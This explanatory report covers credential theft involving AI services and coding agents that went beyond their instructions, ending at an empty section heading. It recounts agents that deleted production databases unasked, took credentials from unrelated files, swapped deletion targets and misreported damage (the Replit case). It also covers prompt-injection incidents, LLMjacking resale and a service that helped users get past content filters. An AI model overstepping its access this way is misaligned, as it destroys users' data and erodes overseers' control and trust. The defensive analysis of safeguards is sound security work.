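Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. In August 2025, an attacker used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy its customers' data from Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep their sales and support records. Salesforce treated requests made with the tokens as coming from Drift, so the attacker didn't need to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce.

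### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft, a sales software company, bought Drift in 2024. According to The Record, customers typically connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to track their dealings with buyers. Salesloft's *Trust Center* says that an administrator opens Drift's settings, chooses Salesforce, logs in to Salesforce and authorizes the connection. Drift then holds an access token and a refresh token, so it can keep using the customer's records without another login.

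Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, which traced the intrusion back to 22 March 2025:

1. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows.
2. The attacker searched for secrets with GitHub access tokens, and took code and secrets stored in environment variables.
3. The attacker entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected systems.
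4. From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export data from Salesforce.

CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary doesn't include this either, or how the attacker moved from GitHub to AWS. An obvious guess is that the attacker used a key found among the stolen secrets.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that on 9 August the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens after confirming the theft on 28 August, and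 advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September.

Multi-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker, who used stolen tokens and didn't have to log in. Salesforce couldn't require a new code with each request because Drift's servers connect to it automatically, with nobody there to enter one.

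Salesforce customers could have blocked the attacker's requests by accepting Drift's token only from the internet addresses Drift uses. Salesloft says that Drift's genuine traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, while the attacker used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The restriction would not stop an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's own systems.

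### Why the attacker searched for more keys

The attacker first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a customer's Salesforce system, then exported records in bulk. The attacker then searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a service for storing and analyzing large amounts of data. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to collect credentials.

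Support cases are a good place to look for credentials. For example, a customer whose data feed has stopped may paste a whole configuration file, including the password, into a support ticket. One of the queries that Salesloft published retrieves the subject, description and comments of each case.

A Drift token gave access only to what the customer had connected, but an AWS key in a support ticket could give access to a separate system. Narrow token permissions therefore protect less when the permitted data contains other credentials. Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate passwords the attacker had already copied. Google told affected companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found. The attacker had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could still see what the attacker had read.

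Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The number of victims is unclear, because the first figure includes organizations that may have lost nothing and the second omits any that did not disclose the breach. It is also unclear how many of the stolen keys the attacker used.

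### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

A similar theft affected Vercel, the cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, through an AI tool that Vercel had not bought. The startup Context.ai offered a service whose agents made documents and presentations and could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let an employee give an outside service that much access to the company's Google Workspace.

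Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment, hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the Context.ai access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account and Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often store keys and passwords. Vercel describes the stolen variables as "non-sensitive", which means that customers had not marked them as sensitive, but they could still contain secrets such as database passwords.

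Vercel says the breach affected a limited subset of customers, and it later added a small number of accounts to that group. It found no tampering with the npm packages it publishes and closed the incident on 16 October.

Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the Drift breach "worked the same way" as the one at Vercel. Both attackers did get in the same way, using valid tokens taken from a supplier's systems without having to log in. But Drift's customers had chosen to connect it to Salesforce, whereas at Vercel one employee's sign-up to Context.ai was enough. A company that reviews only the suppliers it pays would have missed Context.ai. Google Workspace administrators can restrict which outside applications employees may connect, but employees then have to wait for approval before trying a new tool.

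### Stealing access to the models

Attackers also steal keys for AI models so they can use the models while the provider bills the key's owner. The security company Sysdig says it coined the name "LLMjacking" for this in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

Some thieves search public code on GitHub for keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which summarizes research by Google and Mandiant, describes a group that tested such keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. More often, the attackers used a stolen cloud credential to reach a company's AI services, which in several cases they first had to switch on.

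A key can also become more valuable after its owner publishes it. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup'* reports that developers followed Google's guidance and put keys for services such as Google Maps in public apps. CloudSEK found that some of these keys also gave access to Google's Gemini models.

Other thieves look for model servers that require no key. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) notes that internet scanners list newly exposed AI services within hours. The study's honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, imitated several AI services. Three sources used a feature of its imitation LiteLLM gateway to send it a program that steals cloud credentials. Another set of honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*.

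Resellers sell the stolen access through a server that adds a stolen key to each customer request and forwards it to the real provider. When an owner revokes a key, the server switches to another. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers". One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Techzine describes a marketplace, silver.inc, that sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price.

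A single thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million:

| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Calls per second | 17 |
| Cost per call | $2 |
| Cost per hour | $125,000 |
| Jet Night monthly fees needed to equal the bill | 16,700 |

Two dollars is a lot for one chat message. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens (here, the pieces of text that models process), it would buy 200,000 tokens, more text than most novels contain. The calls therefore probably involved very long inputs or more expensive models. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but at the rate in this case, reaching $100,000 would take about 48 minutes.

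Small companies can get such bills too. In February 2026, three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month received a bill for $82,314.44, about 38 years of their normal spending, after two days of unauthorized Gemini use. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that Google held customers responsible for securing their keys and, according to the developers, hadn't offered to reduce the bill. The developers disputed claims that they had knowingly exposed the key.

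### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court over a similar resale business. In February 2025, it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users.

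Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) says that the company noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It alleges that the defendants stole keys from several customers and built a service that used them. A user typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which sent it to the group's server. The server forwarded the request to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen key and returned the image. The tools also helped users get around content filters and could remove the metadata that marked an image as AI-generated.

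Microsoft alleges that the defendants produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. A customer whose key is stolen may therefore find abusive material generated under its account, in addition to bearing the cost.

Microsoft is less certain about how the group got the keys. In its public announcement, Microsoft says the group used customer credentials "scraped from public sources", but in the complaint filed the same day, it says that the precise method is unknown for all the keys and that thieves can also take keys from private systems. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which disrupted the service, but the rest of Microsoft's account consists of allegations.

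### How agents' credentials are stored

Many agent tools still rely on the kind of key that Storm-2139 allegedly stole. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. The study counted software projects, so it didn't measure how many people use each one or how many keys have leaked.

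GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117, or about one in eleven, were valid. The MCP total is small compared with the 28.65 million new secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025, but MCP was only introduced in late 2024. It also excludes keys in private repositories and on developers' laptops, where malware can find them.

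Moving from static keys to OAuth would make permissions easier to limit and revoke. It wouldn't be enough on its own, since the tokens stolen from Drift and Context.ai were OAuth tokens.

### Limiting what a thief can do

Short-lived tokens give a thief less time, but they help much less if the thief also steals the refresh token or can request new tokens, as the agent-framework malware tried to do in November 2026. At the Jet Night thief's rate, even a one-hour token could cost its owner $125,000.

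**Binding a token to a key** makes a copied token useless on another machine. An existing OAuth extension called DPoP works as follows:

1. The client creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key and shares the public one.
2. The service issues a token tied to the public key.
3. With each request, the client sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key.
4. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match.

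The private key needs better protection than the token. If Drift had kept both in the same storage, the attacker could have copied both. Secure hardware can sign requests without releasing the key, but an intruder who controls the client may still be able to use the hardware to sign their own requests. Removing the intruder from the client would end that access, whereas the Drift attacker could use the copied tokens from anywhere.

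Brokers, such as Kodathala's gateway, hold the credentials and add them to approved requests. The agent never has the keys, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal one, and it can't pick one up by itself, as the agent at PocketOS did.

However, a broker is a better target because it holds many credentials in one place. Drift's AWS environment held tokens for many companies, so a single break-in exposed them all. Help Net Security also describes an attacker who used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. A broker therefore needs to keep its customers strictly separated from one another and protect itself against theft.

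**Spending caps** limit the bill even if nobody notices the theft. With a hard limit of $500 a month, nearly three times the Mexican developers' usual spending, the provider would have stopped the requests long before the bill reached $82,000. An alert is weaker because someone has to see it and respond. A cap also has to be one that the stolen credential can't change. TechRadar quotes Google's description of an attacker who moved victims' accounts to pay-as-you-go agreements, then kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around usage limits.

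A hard cap can shut down a company's own service on a busy day. It also does little to stop a thief who uses a small amount for months or who wants data rather than model access.

Revoking tokens quickly requires knowing which tokens exist and who can cancel them. Salesloft could invalidate all of Drift's OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves. Context.ai shut down its AWS environment in March, but shutting down servers doesn't cancel tokens issued by another company. Vercel published the ID of Context.ai's Google app so that other administrators could check whether their employees had connected it.

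Drift's Salesforce tokens worked for at least ten days after the attacker began using them. By comparison, Google reported in September 2026 that an attacker had used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan combines most of these limits in a design called the Agent Authenticator. He begins with four weaknesses that recur in incidents involving coding agents and developers' credentials:

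- **Exposed secrets:** the agent and other programs on the machine can read a credential that works from anywhere.
- **Controls inside the agent:** text that misleads the agent can also get around its safeguards.
- **Excessive scope:** a credential permits more than the task needs and lasts too long.
- **Missing attribution:** a service can't tell an agent's actions from those of its user.

The Drift theft clearly fits the first weakness. The second played no part, because the attacker didn't need to mislead an agent.

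The design borrows from passkeys, a login method in which a device signs a challenge instead of sending a password. A separate program on the agent's machine, called the authenticator, creates a different key for each service and keeps it in secure hardware. The user then signs a "mandate" that lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when the permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval.

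When the agent tries to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. For a risky action, such as publishing a package, it first prompts the user to approve that exact action, possibly on a phone. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key. The program that runs the agent supplies the service's address, so injected text can't cause the model to obtain a signature for an attacker's site.

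Ganesan applied the design to five known incidents or groups of incidents and judged what would have happened:

| Incident | What went wrong | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP attack, 2025 | A public bug report led an agent to publish private code | Contained |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | The title of a proposed code change made coding agents leak secrets | Blocked |
| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Files and branch names in repositories defeated agents' safeguards | Contained |
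| Nx, 2025 | Malware collected credentials from developers' machines | Blocked |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026 | A worm used stolen tokens to publish itself | Blocked |

These are one researcher's predictions about his own design, which he has not yet fully built, and some depend on generous assumptions. The Nx result assumes no credentials on the disk, but developers would keep some there for as long as any service they use requires ordinary keys. The Shai-Hulud result assumes that a maintainer would refuse an unexpected release, but Ganesan acknowledges that people may approve such requests without reading them. He also acknowledges that an attacker with administrator rights on the machine could defeat the check on which program is asking for a signature.

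## PocketOS, April 2026: a coding agent deletes a production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was working on a test copy of the system and used a credential it found on the developer's machine.

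### One request to Railway

Jer Crane, the company's founder, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). PocketOS kept its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud provider Railway. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes four steps:

1. During a routine task in staging (the test copy), the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
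2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out immediately.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live data and its backups, so PocketOS lost both. The most recent backup it could find elsewhere was three months old.

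PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that it was a long-lived, account-scoped token, the broadest kind Railway issues. In Crane's account, the agent found the token by itself, and there was no command to "clean up unused resources". Some reports got this wrong, including Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), which says that the agent was given an API key and misread such a command.

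Crane also says that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or one of its environments, such as staging. However, none of the tokens he lists was limited to managing domains, so if PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, even a narrow token might have been able to delete the live volume.

### Two days of disruption, then a full restore

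On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies that used PocketOS had no record of them. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were still being billed through the payment service Stripe, but their accounts were missing from the restored database.

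When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion by his count, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Reports based on that post described months of lost data, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not recover all of it.

Those reports are out of date, because Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the restoration, and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back. The 30 minutes are counted from when the two men made contact rather than from the deletion, so the rental companies still had about two days of disruption.

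Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who don't set up their own. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable on Railway's website, which may be why Crane believed they were gone. Railway doesn't say which copy it used for the restoration.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the recovery simple. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, an employee tells a customer asking about a volume deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups.

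### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Many headlines called this a confession.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers any question by generating a likely reply to the conversation so far. This conversation included the command, the rules and Crane's complaint, so an apology that listed broken rules was likely whatever caused the deletion. Futurism also notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

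Other evidence supports some of the agent's reply. Railway confirms that it received the request, and Crane confirms that he hadn't asked for a deletion. But the rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and a request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, say the agent had reportedly been told not to touch production. Crane mentions explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but he doesn't quote one with that instruction.

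### Replit, July 2025

An agent's explanation can also be wrong about the damage, as Jason Lemkin found when using Replit's agent. Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with it and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted the production database anyway. SFist (2025) reports that it had also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

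The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. But the data was recoverable. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) credits Replit's rollback. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself. A user who believed the agent might have stopped looking for a backup.

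Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he also said that the company had backups and promised Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

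### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free online data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, lost the course platform's database while using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. He explains what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026).

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. If the file is missing, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet. Its "destroy" command deletes everything the file lists.

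The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On 26 February he ran Terraform from a new computer that didn't have the state file, so Terraform started creating duplicates of existing resources. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file from his previous computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which he didn't notice. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That sounded reasonable to him, so he let it continue. But the old file listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups.

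Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened after the agent restored the old file, which pointed Terraform at the real system.

Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. One of the recovered tables held 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

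| | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Complete a routine task in staging | Change nothing during the code freeze | Delete only the duplicates |
| Access | Token for the whole Railway account | Live database, reached from development | Terraform and the live Amazon account |
| Missing barrier | Delay on deletions through the API | Separate development and production databases | Separate setup for the new site, and deletion protection |
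| What saved the data | Railway's backups | Replit's rollback | A backup held by Amazon |

Kaya and colleagues point out that in all three cases, the instructions didn't stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. The owners were also lucky that a recent, usable copy existed, since none of them knew about it at first, and Crane and Grigorev both had to wait for their provider to find one.

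### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blamed his suppliers. He said Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging production systems, and that he had paid for the best model available and given it explicit safety rules. He also cited a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after a user told it not to run anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this.

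He criticized Railway more harshly, for deleting a volume without confirmation, issuing tokens with such broad powers and storing backups on the same volume as the data. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave customers more access than they needed.

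Critics replied that Crane blamed everyone except his own company. In remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he answered that PocketOS had taken responsibility for its mistake, which was "having a production key on our computer". He also compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for but the car doesn't have.

The comparison is fairer for his complaint about Cursor than for his complaint about the backups. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, but Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere.

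It is harder to judge how much blame belongs to Cursor or the model. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, and he published the final command and the agent's explanation rather than a full log of the session. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The model's part was still serious, because using a credential from an unrelated file to delete something goes well beyond a routine task in staging.

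Grigorev, by contrast, wrote that his incident was his own fault, because he had let the agent run Terraform and had never fully tested his backups.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that several companies can share liability for an agent's actions. One central dispute is whether a company should pay for any harm its agent causes, or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Under the second rule, Railway would have to explain why its API did not delay deletions as its website did, and PocketOS would have to explain why the token was on the developer's machine.

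Insurance may not cover the loss. Leung and colleagues argue that a company has to show what its agent was technically able to do, reconstruct what it did, and match the loss to a policy. If the company can't do all three, it will probably bear the loss itself. They give little weight to a written rule against touching production if the agent also has a token that works there.

### Separate credentials

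An agent that works in staging should have credentials that work only in staging. If it guesses wrong about which database it is deleting, the production system will reject the request. Replit's separation of databases follows this principle, and Grigorev is considering separate Amazon accounts for development and production.

A staging credential alone would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent went looking for another credential. Production credentials also have to be kept where the agent can't read them, such as on a different machine or in a broker like the one described earlier. This slows urgent repairs, since a developer has to switch machines or request temporary access to fix the live system.

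Railway suggests that agents connect through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool or use an old token left in a file on the same machine, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

### Confirmation the agent can't give itself

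Crane wants providers to require confirmation for destructive actions in a form that an agent can't complete. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, probably wouldn't work through an API, because an agent that can identify the volume can usually supply its name. An agent could also answer an "are you sure?" prompt. His other suggestions, a text message or an email, are better as long as the agent can't read the messages. The provider would hold the deletion until a person approved it on another device.

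The person also needs to know what they are approving. Grigorev saw the agent's plan to run "terraform destroy" and didn't object, because he thought it would delete only the duplicates. A list of what the command would delete, including the production database, would have been much more useful than the agent's explanation. He now has the agent prepare a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself.

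People often turn off confirmations because they interrupt the work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who did this while their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents then deleted tables in production. The developers had meant to delete these temporary tables, so the company lost nothing and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. With a different task, the same setup could have destroyed live data.

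Asking only about permanent deletions in production would keep the number of requests low and let automated systems keep deleting their own test databases, which some do many times a day.

A record of each approval could help settle disputes after a deletion, but it doesn't prevent the deletion. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that providers label certain tools as destructive and record whether the user authorized each use. At Replit, such a record could have shown that the agent used the database tool without permission. It is less informative when an agent acts through a general command line, because it may show only that the user didn't approve a command, not what the command deleted.

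Some developers of database tools remove the dangerous command instead. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that version 8 of the database tool Prisma no longer has a reset command. Removing the command protects against an agent that would have used it, but the PocketOS agent called the provider's API directly.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the provider disconnects the data but keeps it for a set period, during which the customer can cancel the deletion. At PocketOS this would probably have reduced two days of disruption to a short outage, since Crane noticed the loss and contacted Railway within ten minutes.

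The delay has to cover both the data and its backups, and apply to every way of deleting them, including old parts of an API that few people use. The credential that requests a deletion also shouldn't be able to shorten the delay, or an agent trying to free up space could remove the data for good. Amazon's deletion protection, which Grigorev has since switched on, has a similar weakness. It blocks accidental deletions, but anyone with enough access can turn it off with another command.

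Even a 48-hour delay can be too short. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on a Friday afternoon, the delay will end before anyone returns to work on Monday. A longer delay costs more in storage and can conflict with a customer's wish, or legal duty, to erase personal data promptly.

Delaying the deletion of a volume also doesn't help if an agent deletes or overwrites individual records, because the volume isn't deleted. Recovering those records requires a backup or a log of changes.

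### Backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. PocketOS kept its own backups on the same volume as the data, so credentials that could delete the volume could delete both. Amazon deleted DataTalks.Club's automatic backups along with its database, as Terraform's request specified. In both cases, the surviving copy was one the customer couldn't see or delete.

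Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in a separate storage service that preserves earlier versions of each file. These would protect him from another mistaken "destroy" command, but an agent with administrator access to the whole Amazon account could still delete the copies directly. A backup in a different account, with credentials that the agent never handles, is safer.

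He also tests his backups every night. After Amazon makes its automatic backup at 2 a.m., a program restores it to a new database and checks that the data is readable. The program then stops the new database, so he pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. If the live database disappears, he can switch to the newest copy.

A nightly backup can be almost a day old when it is needed, so a car rental company that restores from one could lose nearly a day of reservations. More frequent backups, or a continuous log of changes stored elsewhere, would reduce the loss but cost more.

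## OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, 2026: agents that exceeded their instructions

The founder of PocketOS published the details of the deletion at his company the day after it happened. The public has mostly learned of similar incidents at large companies from press reports, leaked documents and the safety reports that AI developers release with new models. These sources often omit the agent's instructions, and the companies dispute some of the conclusions.

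### A deletion at Amazon and bad advice at Meta

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was responsible. *AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026) reviews the incident for the security company HiddenLayer. Engineers had reportedly let Kiro change a customer-facing system without a colleague's approval, which Amazon would normally require for a human engineer's changes. Kiro then chose to delete and recreate the whole environment.

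Amazon describes its incidents as user errors, not AI failures. This is partly fair, because people had let Kiro skip the approval step, and a colleague reviewing the plan would probably have questioned the deletion. But nobody had told Kiro to delete anything. Amazon's internal briefing notes described a pattern of incidents with a "high blast radius" linked to "gen-AI assisted changes", which is hard to explain as a few unrelated user errors.

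At Meta in mid-March 2026, an engineer asked an internal agent for help with a technical problem on a company forum. Someone followed the agent's advice, which exposed a large amount of company and user data for about two hours to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human engineer could have given equally bad advice.

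Meta's defense is stronger than Amazon's because a person took the harmful step, which also makes the Meta incident a weak example of loss of control. Bonner calls the distinction between user error and agent error "largely academic" when agents have the same access as engineers without the same controls. But the distinction matters for prevention, because an approval step could have stopped Kiro, whereas at Meta it would have helped only if the reviewer had recognized that the advice was wrong.

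### GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 9 July, estimates how often an agent goes too far. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, with GPT-5.5. OpenAI made the estimate in four steps:

1. It took records of coding sessions in which its own staff had used GPT-5.5 or an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and removed the agent's final turn, meaning its response to the user's last message.
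2. Each model produced a new final turn from the same starting point. A turn can include many commands.
3. Another model simulated the results of those commands, using a copy of the code from the time of the session, so the agents couldn't damage real systems.
4. An automated monitor rated any misbehavior in the new turn from 0 to 4.

The published rates are for severity 3, behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking and uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol take any.

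| Severity 3 behavior | Share of final turns | Expected per million |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions, GPT-5.5 | 0.003% | 30 |
| Destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.019% | 190 |
| Circumventing restrictions, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.251% | 2,510 |

Destructive actions were thus about six times as common with the newer model. The last figure comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, which describes it as one in 400 coding tasks, but it is actually one in 400 final turns. One task can take many turns, so the risk over a whole task could be higher, but OpenAI didn't measure the earlier turns.

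OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low. But at 190 per million, a company whose developers send their agents 50,000 requests a day would have nine or ten destructive actions a day. The number could well be lower, because OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects make the problem worse.

Comparing such rare events requires a very large sample. In 100,000 turns, one would expect about 19 destructive actions from GPT-5.6 Sol and three from GPT-5.5. But OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The simulation also seems fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to tell a real session from a simulated one, the model was wrong 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

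In one of the card's examples from this real use, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, labeled 1, 2 and 3. When the agent couldn't find them, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

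In another example, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running. When the job couldn't read its files in the cloud, the model searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorized it to move credentials. The PocketOS incident started in a similar way.

### Users' reports of deleted files

Users began reporting similar losses within days of the card's publication. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) collects several posts from July. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI startup OthersideAI, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted his entire production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost some files but had backups.

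These are the users' own accounts, and The Indian Express cautions that there is no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI partly confirmed the accounts, saying the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions (Willison, 2026). Most of the deletions occurred when users ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in full access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions.

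Programs find a user's personal folder through a setting called HOME. Sottiaux said GPT-5.6 tried to point this setting at a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real personal folder. That could explain Shumer's loss, but not the loss of a production database. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), Lemos's agent decided without being asked to run "destructive integration tests".

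Vaughan also says that every reported deletion happened in full access mode without a sandbox. OpenAI's Sottiaux said only that this was most common. The sandbox appears to have mattered more than the model's intentions, because an agent confined to one project folder can't delete the rest of the disk by mistake.

### The wiki incident and OpenAI's published cases

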